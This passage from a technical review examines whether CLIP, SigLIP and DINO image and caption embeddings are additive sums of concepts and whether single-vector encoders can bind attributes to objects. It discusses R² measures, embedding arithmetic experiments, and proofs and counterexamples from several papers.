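| Measure | What it can establish | What can inflate it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | Share of variation that per-factor vectors account for | Few combinations, shared words | Random vectors, untrained encoder |
| Tree reconstruction error | Fit of a chosen rule for combining parts | Embeddings that barely differ, a flexible rule | Random attributes, a rule fixed in advance |
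| Cosine of phrase and summed words | Rough agreement in direction | A large common mean | Subtracting the mean, single words, shuffled labels |
| Retrieval of the right composite | Whether a sum identifies a combination | Easy wrong candidates, shared words | Candidates that differ in one value, untrained encoder |

The effect of few combinations is easy to underestimate. For random vectors on a grid of $n_1$ by $n_2$ values, the expected R² is

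$$\frac{n_1+n_2-2}{n_1n_2-1}.$$

That is 0.67 for two colors and two shapes, 0.39 for eight colors and three shapes, and 0.01 for MIT-States. Leaving combinations out avoids this problem, but not the problem of binding. In the three-coordinate example, the prediction for the red cube from the other three objects is (1, 1, −0.3). Its cosine with the true vector is 0.96 and the nearest object is the red cube, but the third coordinate has the wrong sign, and that is the only coordinate that records which color goes with which shape in a two-object scene.

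Captions with the same words in a different order test more directly for what a sum of words leaves out. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one spatial relation, such as "on" to "beneath", in captions of several sentences. In the text encoder of CLIP (ViT-B/32), the new embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with the old ones. Changing an object's color gave 0.943. As the four-coordinate version of the example shows, such high similarities don't rule out a perfectly readable difference.

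They therefore took 1,280 short captions such as "cat on mat", swapped the two nouns, and trained a classifier on the embeddings to tell originals from swapped versions. It was right 57.4% of the time on new captions, where word counts alone would give exactly 50%, so the embeddings are not strict bags of words. Garg and Shani treat the result as an upper bound on how well CLIP encodes order, because originals are usually more plausible and the classifier may partly detect that. But the result could also be an underestimate, because only plausibility distinguishes originals from swapped captions as a group. Even if an encoder recorded perfectly which noun came first, the classifier might do little better than chance. Colored cubes and spheres avoid this problem, because a classifier can learn to report the color of the cube, and neither answer is more plausible.

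## Measuring additive structure in image embeddings

Some combinations of attribute and object, such as a blue dog, can't be photographed because they don't exist, even though it's easy to write captions for them. Photographs also contain noise, meaning everything the label leaves out. A picture labeled "a red car" also shows a road, perhaps a driver, and particular lighting. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), which breaks CLIP embeddings into sums of a few concepts, treats lighting and camera angle as such noise.

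### Averaging photographs on a sphere

Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) adapted the ideal-word method to labeled photographs in *Not Only Text*. They averaged the embeddings of many photographs for each combination of labels, so that details such as roads and drivers mostly cancel out. They used only the combinations that had photographs.

They also changed the geometry. Cosine similarity ignores length, so CLIP's embeddings in effect lie on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere usually lies off it. Berasi and colleagues did the adding in a flat space that touches the sphere at one point, much as a map flattens part of the globe:

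1. Find the point $\mu$ on the sphere with the smallest total squared angle to the embeddings.
2. Replace each embedding $u$ by a vector in the flat space. It points from $\mu$ toward $u$, and its length is the angle $\theta$ between them:
$$\text{Log}_\mu(u)=\theta\,\frac{u-(\mu\cdot u)\mu}{\|u-(\mu\cdot u)\mu\|}.$$
3. Average these vectors over all photographs with the same label, such as "red car". Photographs that CLIP matches better to the label's caption count for more.
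4. Average the results over all available combinations that contain "red" to get a direction for red. Do the same for every other attribute and object.
5. Add an attribute's direction to an object's direction to get $v$, and return to the sphere:
$$\text{Exp}_\mu(v)=\cos(\|v\|)\,\mu+\sin(\|v\|)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

This gives a vector for every combination, including those without photographs. But the averages in step 4 can give incorrect directions when combinations are missing, even if the embeddings are perfectly additive. In a two-dimensional example, suppose a red car is at (1, 1), a red apple is at (1, −1), a blue car is at (−1, 1), and there is no blue apple. Additivity would put the blue apple at (−1, −1). The mean of the three known points is (1/3, 1/3), so the direction for blue is (−4/3, 2/3) and the direction for apple is (2/3, −4/3). Adding both to the mean puts the blue apple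 at (−1/3, −1/3) instead. The direction for blue includes part of the direction for car, because the only blue thing in the set is a car.

Berasi and colleagues saw something similar when they used an image generator to turn their sums into pictures. The direction for "inflated" also produced round objects, and the one for "boat" produced water.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found concept vectors by solving equations instead of taking averages. Each equation sets an image's embedding equal to the sum of its concept vectors, and the solution is the set of vectors that best fits all the images. In the example, blue car minus red car plus red apple gives exactly (−1, −1).

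### Naming photographs with image directions

Berasi and colleagues tested their sums as labels for new photographs from UT-Zappos and MIT-States, using CLIP (ViT-L/14). The area column summarizes the trade-off between accuracy on combinations from training and accuracy on new ones.

| Labels | UT-Zappos: attribute | Object | Area | MIT-States: attribute | Object | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
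| Full captions | 24.1% | 58.3% | 4.4 | 33.0% | 52.1% | 11.1 |
| Caption sums, flat | 24.1% | 58.8% | 4.0 | 30.6% | 51.2% | 8.2 |
| Caption sums, sphere | 25.3% | 60.0% | 6.4 | 32.6% | 51.7% | 10.0 |
| Image sums, flat | 13.9% | 52.6% | 0.9 | 15.3% | 30.5% | 2.0 |
| Image sums, sphere | 36.3% | 64.1% | 13.9 | 28.1% | 45.3% | 8.6 |

On UT-Zappos, image sums did far better than captions, but the comparison favors them because the image directions come from labeled photographs in the same dataset, about 1,400 per attribute and 1,900 per object. Captions did better on MIT-States, which has noisier labels and only about 260 photographs per attribute and 120 per object. With SigLIP, a stronger model, image sums no longer had an advantage on UT-Zappos.

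Accuracy on new combinations is a better test of additivity, because the method has no photographs of them. The best accuracy with image sums on these combinations was 56% for UT-Zappos and 36% for MIT-States, compared with 46% and 45% for captions. So directions learned from some combinations carry over to others.

Berasi and colleagues conclude from the flat version's poor results that image embeddings are closely additive only if one accounts for the curvature of the sphere. But the curvature seems too mild to explain a drop from 13.9 to 0.9. On UT-Zappos, the average angle between an embedding and the center is 0.49 radians, or 28 degrees. At that angle, projecting a vector straight onto the flat space instead of measuring along the arc would shorten it by only 4%. Another possible cause is that the sums differ in length in the flat version. Sums on the sphere always have length one,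 but the flat version, as described, doesn't normalize them, so a dot product favors some labels whatever the photograph shows.

The directions also helped with unwanted associations on Waterbirds, where classifying photographs by the two bird directions alone raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 44.4% to 86.4%. Caption-based ideal words reached 64.6%. Each bird direction gives land and water backgrounds equal weight, so the backgrounds cancel when one direction is subtracted from the other. But the classifier ignores a new photograph's background only if that difference is also roughly perpendicular to the direction from land to water. The higher accuracy is therefore evidence that bird type and background have nearly perpendicular directions.

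Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality with Primitives* that new combinations can be recognized by comparing a photograph with the attribute and object directions separately and adding the two scores, without summing the directions first. This is expected, since $x\cdot(v_a+v_o)=x\cdot v_a+x\cdot v_o$, and the two methods differ only in how they handle length and curvature.

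Like the earlier naming tests with captions, these tasks don't test binding. A sum of directions doesn't specify how the concepts combine, which is easier to see in the pictures Berasi and colleagues generated. The sum of the directions for "tiger" and "horse" produced something close to a zebra.

### Additivity across encoders

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested more than two dozen encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on image sets that contain every combination of factor values. The DINO models learn from images alone. PUG-Animal has computer-generated animals that vary in character, background, size and texture. dSprites has simple flat shapes that vary in six factors, and MPI3D has real objects that vary in seven.

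Their R² differs from the one used for captions. They train a linear probe for each factor and keep only the directions that the probes use, which discards information about anything else in the image. Then they whiten the embeddings, rescaling them so that every remaining direction has the same variance. Without whitening, a single strong factor can make R² high even when the rest of the embedding isn't additive.

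The earlier three-coordinate example shows what each step does. Its coordinates record color, shape and a small interaction, and its R² is 0.995. Whitening alone would make the interaction as large as the other two coordinates and lower R² to 0.67. But probes for color and shape use only the first two coordinates. Keeping just those removes the interaction, and with it the information about which color goes with which shape, so R² becomes exactly 1. The score therefore measures how cleanly an embedding separates factors for classifiers that each predict one factor. A high score doesn't rule out binding information in the discarded directions.

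The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained one. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models had similar scores. So a sum accounts for roughly half of the whitened variation, and the rest is spread over many directions with none dominant. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh take this spread as a sign that the remainder has no structure. I'd be careful with that inference because 68 characters and 64 backgrounds allow 67 × 63 = 4,221 independent interactions, so real interactions could be just as spread out.

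They also measured the angles between factors, using the absolute cosine between the directions of individual values. Two values of the same factor averaged about 0.54. Values of different factors averaged 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained encoder. Random directions in a 512-dimensional space would average about 0.035, so the factors are close to perpendicular but still overlap a little.

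Most factors with a natural order take up few dimensions. In an OpenCLIP model, one dimension captured 95% of the variation among the six sizes in dSprites, and four captured the same share among ten vertical positions in MPI3D. Factors such as the animal's character took up more, perhaps because each character combines several attributes.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Encoders with more additive embeddings (higher R²) were more accurate on all three datasets. The pattern held when they varied the share of training combinations from 0.1% to 99.9%, and when they replaced the trained probes with CLIP-type text embeddings. They prove that, under idealized conditions, this kind of generalization requires additive embeddings with perpendicular factors. The correlation is weaker evidence, since a generally better encoder might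 improve on both measures for other reasons. Accuracy here also only requires naming each factor separately, which a bag of concepts can do.

### Scenes as sums of objects

Studying binding requires scenes with at least two objects. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh tested both levels of their approximation, which treats scenes as sums of objects and objects as sums of concepts.

The vector for an object, such as a red elephant, is the average embedding of all scenes that contain it. The vectors for single concepts are computed the same way. A second version takes a separate average for each position in the scene. The table shows R² without and then with separate positions. The images come from PUG:SPARE, where 12 colors and 8 animals make 96 objects and 7,392 scenes. The captions describe 10,000 scenes made from 100 objects.

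| Encoder | Scenes from objects | Objects from concepts | Scenes from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Untrained, captions | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| CLIP, images | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.35 / 0.83 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| DINOv2, images | 0.78 / 0.86 | – | – |
| Untrained, images | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.34 |

Random vectors would score about 0.01, so these values don't result from having too few combinations.

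Additive structure holds fairly well at both levels, and objects explain more of the variation than concepts do. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh describe the last column as a bag of concepts that explains up to 84% of the variation for captions and 71% for images. The image figure depends heavily on position. With one vector per concept, a sum explains only 30%. Reaching 71% presumably requires separate vectors for "red on the left" and "red on the right". Such a sum is not a strict bag of concepts, because swapping the colors changes its terms.

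Even so, a linear classifier couldn't use this sum to tell whether the elephant is red regardless of which side it is on. Adding the embeddings for both arrangements of a red elephant and a blue goat gives a total that contains red, blue, elephant and goat once on the left and once on the right. A blue elephant and a red goat give the same total. The two pairs of embeddings therefore have the same midpoint, so no linear classifier can separate them. A linear classifier that works for both arrangements has to use interaction terms.

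Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh also added the vectors of each scene's two objects and looked for the actual embedding nearest to the sum. It belonged to the right scene 93% of the time for CLIP on PUG:SPARE and 86% for DINOv2, compared with 25% for an untrained encoder. The wrong candidates included the scene with the colors swapped, so matching the set of concepts would not have been enough to identify the right scene.

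### Replacing an object by arithmetic

If scenes are sums of objects, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's should produce the embedding of a different scene. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh computed

$$\tilde z=f(x)-u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{green cube}}$$

for scenes such as a red cube with a blue sphere, and checked whether the nearest actual embedding belonged to a green cube with a blue sphere. On CLEVR's colored shapes, this worked essentially every time for CLIP and 89% of the time for DINOv2. It worked 97% of the time for CLIP even when the object vectors came from images of single objects. This is good evidence that an object contributes nearly the same vector alone and in company.

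The edits were much less reliable when the two objects shared a concept, such as a red cube and a red sphere.

| Encoder and scenes | No shared concept | Shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 99% | 73% |
| CLIP, CLEVR | 100% | 38% |
| DINOv2, CLEVR | 89% | 30% |
| CLIP, CLEVR-2D (flat shapes) | 99% | 14% |
| DINOv2, CLEVR-2D | 97% | 14% |

When the two objects in a CLEVR scene shared a concept, such as red, CLIP's success with vectors from single objects fell to 8%. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh suggest that the two objects' contributions overlap, which makes it hard to change one without disturbing the other. This could happen if a red cube and a red sphere together don't make an embedding twice as red, because subtracting the cube's redness would then also remove some of the sphere's. Weaker edits often worked better in these scenes, which fits that explanation.

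A sum of object vectors approximates an image embedding well mainly when the objects differ from each other. Linear probes succeeded more often on the edited embeddings than the nearest-scene test. For CLIP on CLEVR with a shared concept, the probes still identified the intended objects in 77% of cases.

### Subtracting concepts and objects

In the removal experiment, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh tested which part of an embedding a linear probe needs. They subtracted either the four concept vectors of a scene or its two object vectors, then trained new probes on what was left. They counted a scene as correct only if the probe ranked every concept or object in it above all the absent ones.

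| Encoder and subtraction | Images: concepts | Images: objects | Captions: concepts | Captions: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLIP, concepts | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| CLIP, objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Untrained, nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Untrained, concepts | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Untrained, objects | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

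Subtracting the concepts makes individual colors and animals almost impossible to read, but a probe can still detect which combinations are present. The remainder includes the interaction terms, which a linear classifier needs for binding, by the argument about the elephant and the goat. Like the three-coordinate example, CLIP's embeddings are mostly additive but contain readable binding information.

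The collapse in accuracy after subtracting objects is less informative, because the procedure nearly guarantees it. An object's vector is the average of the scenes that contain it. After it is subtracted, the remainders have about the same average for every object, so a linear classifier has little basis for telling the objects apart. The untrained encoder shows the same collapse, and it also keeps most of its object accuracy on images when the concepts are removed, so this pattern alone is not evidence of training. CLIP differs in how accurately a probe can identify the objects before anything is subtracted.

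As a control, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh subtracted the vectors of the wrong concepts or objects, and accuracy in CLIP stayed high. But in the untrained text encoder, subtracting the wrong objects raised object accuracy from 0.60 to 0.93. The subtraction depends on the true labels, so it can add information about them to the embedding. This added information can't explain the accuracies of 0.85 and 0.99 in CLIP, because a sum of concept vectors contains no binding information that a linear classifier could use.

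The exact size of the effect on images is less certain. In another set of results for PUG:SPARE, object accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.73. On CLEVR, it fell from 0.93 to 0.77, and more concept information remained after the subtraction, with an accuracy of 0.28.

### Additivity without captions

DINOv2 was trained without captions, but its scene embeddings are as close to sums of objects as CLIP's. On CLEVR they are slightly closer, with an R² of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for CLIP. Subtracting the concepts also has a similar effect. On PUG:SPARE, it reduces DINOv2's concept accuracy from 0.95 to 0.04 but its object accuracy only from 0.79 to 0.62. Contrastive training on images and captions therefore can't be the only source of additive structure, and finding this structure in CLIP doesn't show that the captions caused it.

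Some of the additivity may come from the images themselves. If two objects don't overlap and the background is fixed, then apart from shadows and reflections, the pixel values are exactly the background plus the change each object makes. A linear encoder would preserve this sum perfectly. This may partly explain why an untrained image encoder already reaches 0.47 to 0.53, just as shared words made untrained caption embeddings partly additive. The same argument doesn't work for color and shape, because painting a cube red changes different pixels from painting a sphere red.

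Real scenes are messier, and there is little evidence on them. In CLEVR scenes with three objects, object vectors explained 72% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings and concept vectors explained 67%. When objects partly hid each other, these values fell only to 70% and 65%, but the sum of the object vectors identified the right scene 65% of the time, down from 76%.

The test with the most natural-looking pictures used 625 images from an image generator, each showing two everyday objects, such as a striped mug and a floral backpack. The sum of the object vectors identified the right picture in 54% of cases, and in 81% when the only options were the right picture, one with the concepts recombined and two random ones. Chance would be 0.16% and 25%, but this comparison is probably too generous because each object appears in each position in only 25 pictures, and the averages used as object vectors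 apparently include the target picture. Leaving that picture out of the averages would show how much of the 54% comes from additive structure.

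## Mathematical arguments: why scores favor sums, and whether one vector can bind

Several groups have used proofs to try to explain why training should make CLIP's embeddings close to sums, and to determine whether a model with one vector per image and one per caption could bind at all. Measurements of how close the embeddings come to sums don't answer either question.

### Additive captions and independent factors

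Trager and colleagues start from the way CLIP's loss turns similarities into probabilities. A trained model defines a joint probability for every caption $x$ and image $y$,

$$\log p(x,y)=u_x\cdot v_y+c,$$

with a constant $c$ and the temperature absorbed into the vectors. Take a grid of captions, one for each combination $z=(z_1,\dots,z_k)$, and suppose their embeddings are additive. For a given image, the probability of each combination is then

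$$p(z\mid y)\;\propto\;e^{u_z\cdot v_y}\;\propto\;e^{u_{z_1}\cdot v_y}\cdots e^{u_{z_k}\cdot v_y}.$$

The common mean drops out because it multiplies every combination by the same number. This leaves a product with one term per factor, so the factors are conditionally independent given the image. For example, learning the shape gives no information about the color beyond what the image already gives.

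The converse also holds. If color and shape are independent given every image, then

$$p(\text{red cube}\mid y)\,p(\text{blue sphere}\mid y)=p(\text{red sphere}\mid y)\,p(\text{blue cube}\mid y),$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$(u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}-u_{\text{red sphere}}-u_{\text{blue cube}})\cdot v_y=0.$$

If the image embeddings span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the bracket is zero and the four caption embeddings form a parallelogram. The same argument applies to every pair of factors and values, so caption embeddings are additive exactly when the factors are conditionally independent given any image.

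The condition is strict because it also constrains the probabilities of the wrong labels. If an image is 90% likely to be red rather than blue and 90% likely to be a cube rather than a sphere, the probabilities must be 81% for "red cube", 9% for "red sphere", 9% for "blue cube" and 1% for "blue sphere". A model could label every image correctly and still violate the condition by dividing the remaining probability differently among the wrong labels.

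The bracket is also four times the red cube's interaction term, $i$. With an explicit temperature $\tau$, the ratio of the two products above is $e^{4\,i\cdot v_y/\tau}$, so a small deviation from additivity can have a large effect. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, an interaction term that contributes only 0.05 to the similarity makes one product 17 times the other.

For pictures of single objects, conditional independence is a reasonable approximation, since one can mostly see an object's color without knowing its shape. This is one reason to expect caption embeddings to be additive. Another is that CLIP (ViT-L/14) has 768 dimensions, too few to give each of the 28,175 labels of MIT-States an independent direction, while additive embeddings of those labels need at most 359. These reasons don't fully explain the additivity, because untrained encoders are already partly additive when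 captions share words.

Trager and colleagues also give two weaker conditions. Under the first, the most likely value of each factor for a given image doesn't depend on the other factors. If "red" scores higher than "blue" with every shape, it also scores higher on average over the shapes. The additive approximation is built from such averages, so it gives the same label as the full captions. This helps explain why ideal words worked about as well as captions for labeling photographs.

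The second condition is that the whole ranking of a factor's values stays the same whatever the other factors are. If this holds for image vectors in every direction, the caption vectors must be exactly additive. The step from blue to red must point the same way for cubes as for spheres, because otherwise some image vector would give red a higher score than blue for cubes but a lower one for spheres. The same argument applies to the shape steps, so the four caption vectors form a parallelogram unless they all lie on one line. Real image vectors don't cover every direction, so in practice the condition favors additivity but doesn't guarantee it.

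### Two objects break the independence

Suppose the model sees a red cube next to a blue sphere and is given four captions: "red cube", "blue sphere", "red sphere" and "blue cube". The first two are true, so an ideal model would give them 50% each and the other two nothing. Each color and each shape then has a probability of 50%. Color and shape are completely dependent, because knowing the color determines the shape. If they were independent, all four captions would get 25%.

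The weaker conditions fail too, since the best shape is "cube" for red and "sphere" for blue. With additive captions, any image vector $v$ satisfies

$$v\cdot u_{\text{red cube}}+v\cdot u_{\text{blue sphere}}=v\cdot u_{\text{red sphere}}+v\cdot u_{\text{blue cube}},$$

so the two true captions can't both score higher than the two false ones. The model can still put "red cube" first by favoring red over blue and cube over sphere, but this puts "blue sphere" last.

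The argument that makes additivity plausible for single objects therefore makes it implausible where binding matters. The effect on CLIP depends on how often it has to distinguish captions that differ only in binding during training.

Whether additivity prevents binding also depends on the choice of factors. In captions of the form "a [color] cube and a [color] sphere", the cube's color can be one factor and the sphere's color the other. A clear image shows both colors, so given the image, neither color adds information about the other. The embeddings of these captions can be exactly additive and still bind color to shape, because "the cube is red" and "the sphere is red" have different vectors. Trager and colleagues' theorem is therefore not an argument against binding in general.

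### Generalizing to new combinations

In their 2026 study of additivity across encoders, Uselis and colleagues derive additive structure from a different requirement, that a classifier should work on combinations it hasn't seen. They assume a fixed encoder, $k$ factors with two values each, and one linear classifier per factor, trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The training set may be either any selection of slightly more than half the combinations, or one combination and the $k$ others that each differ from it in one factor.

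They require that every combination of predictions be possible, that classifiers trained on any allowed set be correct on all combinations, and that all these classifiers assign the same probabilities to every input. They call the last requirement stability. Together, these requirements imply that the embeddings are exactly additive and that the directions of different factors are perpendicular.

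The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on separable data moves a linear classifier toward the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. If the training set has one blue object and several red ones, the blue object must lie exactly on the edge of the margin because it is the only one of its class. In other allowed training sets, other objects are the only one of their class, and by stability the boundary is the same for all these sets. So every object lies exactly on the edge, and changing an object's shape can't change its color score.

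The widest margin also runs along the shortest line between the two classes. Uselis and colleagues show that this line connects two objects that differ only in color. Changing the color therefore always adds the same vector, which makes the embeddings additive. Changing the shape doesn't affect the color score, so shape changes must be perpendicular to that vector.

The proof depends heavily on stability. If a red cube is at (1, 1), a red sphere at (1, −1), a blue cube at (−1, 1) and a blue sphere at (−3, −2), the signs of the coordinates still give every color and shape, but the points don't form a parallelogram. Training on different sets of three objects gives boundaries with different slopes, which violates stability. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and suggest relaxing it. They also point out that the proof holds the encoder fixed and retrains the classifiers, whereas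 in practice the encoder is trained once, on one dataset.

Linear classifiers for $k$ factors need at least $k$ dimensions. This minimum doesn't depend on how many values each factor has, because the values can lie along a line, as sizes do. In experiments on synthetic data, training with cross-entropy came close to this minimum, while a binary version of the loss typically needed about $2k$ dimensions. So 512 dimensions are more than enough for recognizing concepts.

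Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concept values doesn't capture which attribute belongs to which object. Their theorem still matters for binding, because a sum of exactly additive object representations can't record the pairing.

Only perfect stability rules out binding, so slightly relaxing that requirement allows an embedding to bind while classifiers still generalize well. In the earlier example where a small third coordinate recorded the pairing, a color classifier trained on any three of the objects still classifies the fourth correctly, though the boundaries differ by up to 11 degrees depending on which three are used.

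### The claim that no CLIP-like space can bind

Kang and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion. They consider ideal encoders, which may assign any unit vectors to images and captions, so a failure could not be the fault of poor training. They then list conditions that the vectors should meet:

1. Images match the objects they show, and images of the same object with different attributes are more similar than images of different objects.
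2. Attributes affect the embedding, and swapping them between two objects changes it.
3. Embeddings reflect locations and spatial relations.
4. Embeddings handle negation correctly.

They claim to prove that no space meeting the first condition can meet any of the others. If they are right, retraining or fine-tuning can't repair CLIP. They propose comparing its patch and word vectors instead of single embeddings.

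The proof for binding has two steps. The first, their Lemma 1, places the image of two objects. It should be similar to images of each object and dissimilar to images of all others, so they choose the unit vector $w$ that maximizes

$$w\cdot v(x_1)+w\cdot v(x_2)-\sum_{j\geq 3}w\cdot v(x_j),$$

where $v(x_j)$ is the image embedding of object $x_j$. They argue that in high dimensions the sum of all the object vectors is close to zero. The best $w$ is then the sum $v(x_1)+v(x_2)$, scaled to length one.

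Lemma 2 adds attributes. By the first condition, a red cube must stay close to a cube in general, so they write

$$v(\text{red cube})=(1-\delta)\,v(\text{cube})+s,$$

where $\delta$ is small and $s$ is the change due to redness. The image of a red cube should also be closer to the word "red" than other cubes are, so $s$ must point partly toward $u(\text{red})$. They then assume that it points exactly that way, $s=p\,u(\text{red})$. For objects that are equally similar to the word "red", the scaling requirement gives the same $p$. Adding up the two objects, up to scaling, gives

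$$v(\text{red cube, blue sphere})\propto(1-\delta)\big(v(\text{cube})+v(\text{sphere})\big)+p\,u(\text{red})+q\,u(\text{blue}).$$

Swapping the colors leaves this unchanged.

The whole proof depends on the assumption about $s$. Under it, redness shifts every object by the same vector, so the interaction terms are zero. Lemma 2 then repeats the earlier observation that a sum of concepts can't bind. The conditions don't require this assumption, and Kang and colleagues themselves call it strong.

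In their supplement, they test $s=p\,u(\text{red})+\varepsilon$ with random $\varepsilon$ at various weights and find that the swapped scenes still have a cosine similarity of about 1. But their condition requires only that the similarity be below 1, and independent noise for each object satisfies it. Random noise is also the wrong test of an ideal encoder, because an image encoder and a text encoder could assign the same $\varepsilon$ to "red cube", and then even a small $\varepsilon$ would identify the right caption.

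The first lemma has a similar weakness. Many vectors satisfy its conditions, which are inequalities, but the proof uses only the single vector that maximizes one expression. The claim that the object vectors sum to about zero holds for a perfectly symmetric arrangement but not in general. For example, the sum of 500 random unit vectors has length about 22. Still, scenes in CLIP are roughly sums of objects, so it is fair to grant this lemma and examine only the second.

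### A code that binds

A concrete counterexample needs only one more ingredient than a sum of concepts. Give every object, every attribute and every object-attribute pair its own unit vector, all perpendicular to each other. Represent each object as

$$w_{\text{red cube}}=e_{\text{red}}+e_{\text{cube}}+0.5\,e_{\text{red,cube}},$$

add up the objects in a scene, and scale the result to length one. Let both encoders use the same code.

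An image of a red cube and a blue sphere has four concept vectors and two interaction vectors, so the squared length of their sum is 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4.5. The correct caption has the same vector as the image and scores 1. The swapped caption shares only the four concept vectors and scores 4/4.5, or 0.89. The interaction vectors also distinguish captions for single objects. The caption "red cube" scores 0.71 and "red sphere" scores 0.63, whereas both scored 0.71 with a pure sum of concepts.

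This version fails one part of the first condition. The image of a red cube is as similar to a red sphere as to a blue cube, because color and shape have equal weight. Doubling the weight of the object vectors fixes this. The table shows the results of checking the revised code, with $e_{\text{cube}}$ and $e_{\text{red}}$ as the vectors for the words "cube" and "red" on their own.

| Condition | Requirement | Cosine similarities |
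|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | A cube image fits "cube" better than "sphere" | 0.87 against 0 |
| 1.1 | An image of a cube and a sphere fits "cube" better than "cylinder" | 0.62 against 0 |
| 1.2 | A red cube is closer to a blue cube than to any sphere | 0.76 against at most 0.19 |
| 2.1 | Red and blue cubes have different embeddings | 0.76, below 1 |
| 2.2 | A red cube fits "red" better than a blue cube does | 0.44 against 0 |
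| 2.3 | A scene and its swapped version have different embeddings | 0.95, below 1 |

So the first two conditions are compatible, even when scenes are sums of objects. The code also matches every scene to the right caption, which the conditions don't require.

The other conditions can be met in the same space. Locations and relations, such as "on the left side" or "the left one of the two", can be treated as further attributes of an object, with their own interaction vectors. Negation can be handled by adding one direction $n$ perpendicular to everything else and embedding "not a cube" as $n-e_{\text{cube}}$, scaled to length one. This vector's cosine similarity is −0.71 with "cube", 0 with "sphere" and 0.5 with "not a sphere", the order that Kang and colleagues require. Their proof that negation is impossible again replaces the required inequalities with a stricter condition, that "not a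 cube" must be the single best vector, the exact opposite of "cube".

With $m$ objects and $n$ attributes, the code needs $m+n+mn$ dimensions. That is 35 for three shapes and eight colors, but 28,535 for MIT-States, far more than CLIP has. However, the pair vectors needn't be exactly perpendicular, because as long as both encoders give a scene the same vector, the correct caption scores 1 and any caption with a different vector scores less. The entry-by-entry products that Hersche and colleagues used would generate nearly perpendicular pair vectors by a rule, even for pairs that never occurred in training.

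Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, restates the requirements as two conditions and derives how many dimensions they need. Each image must score higher with its own caption than with the caption of any different scene, by some margin, and higher with every object it contains than with any absent one. If the vocabulary has enough objects, vectors that rank the objects correctly in all scenes of up to $k$ objects exist exactly when there are at least $2k$ dimensions, and such vectors can then also meet the caption condition. By this count, 512 dimensions would be enough for scenes of up to 256 objects, though the margin could be tiny.

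Lo concludes that any proof that such models can't bind needs an additional assumption. Lo's conditions differ somewhat from Kang and colleagues', so Lo's result doesn't directly refute their theorem. However, the code above meets Kang and colleagues' conditions as written.

Evidence also suggests that CLIP itself gives the swapped scenes different embeddings. Koishigarina and colleagues trained classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings to detect an object in a cluttered scene. The object shared its color with some of the other objects and its shape with others, so only the combination set it apart, but the classifiers could still find it. Researchers have also trained models that use two separate encoders and still bind attributes to objects.

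### What is left of the argument

A weaker version of Kang and colleagues' position, that training favors an additive solution, is much harder to dismiss. They assume that redness shifts every object equally, and Uselis and colleagues derive this property for an encoder that generalizes perfectly. An encoder that learned a separate interaction for each attribute-object pair would have none for a new pair, which is the same trade-off as with Lewis and colleagues' adjective matrices. Training on single objects, or on captions that rarely differ only in a swap, would then favor the additive solution and produce an encoder much like CLIP.

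But this shows only that binding is difficult to learn, not that it is impossible. With a product rule, an encoder can produce interactions for new pairs without learning each one, so the trade-off depends on whether the encoder learns such a rule. Retraining could help if it favored such a rule.

When one vector has to encode a whole scene, the correct caption's advantage over the swapped one shrinks as the number of objects grows. If each object has its own perpendicular vector and the scene is their scaled sum, Lo calculates that the correct caption scores higher by about $2/k$ for $k$ objects, which is 1 for two objects and 0.2 for ten. The mixed code with equal weights has a smaller advantage of about $0.22/k$, or 0.02 for ten objects, because most of each vector encodes concepts that both captions share.

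Another limit comes from wanting similar captions to have similar embeddings. Suppose a caption and its swap both have cosine similarity of at least $1-\delta$ with a neutral description that lists the same words without pairing them. Then Lo shows that for any image,

$$v\cdot(u-u')\;\leq\;\|u-u'\|\;\leq\;2\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

The first step holds because $v$ has length one. The second holds because two vectors close to the same point can't be far from each other.

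Lo measured these quantities in the text encoders of 18 models, using 675 sets of two objects and two colors. In CLIP (ViT-B/32), the average distance between a caption and its swap was 0.24, or a cosine similarity of about 0.97. The upper limit on this distance, $2\sqrt{2\delta}$, was 0.94. Across the models, the distance was 25% to 35% of the limit, so Lo infers that the need for smooth embeddings does not explain the models' weak binding.

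That inference depends on the neutral description. A bare list of objects and colors is worded differently from a normal caption, and this alone can increase $\delta$ and raise the limit. The distance of 0.24 is easier to interpret, since it shows that CLIP's text encoder gives swapped captions different vectors. The similarity of 0.97 is also close to the 0.95 of the code that binds perfectly, so a value near 1 in Kang and colleagues' simulations doesn't mean that binding has failed. CLIP can use the difference between swapped captions only if its image embeddings vary in the same direction.

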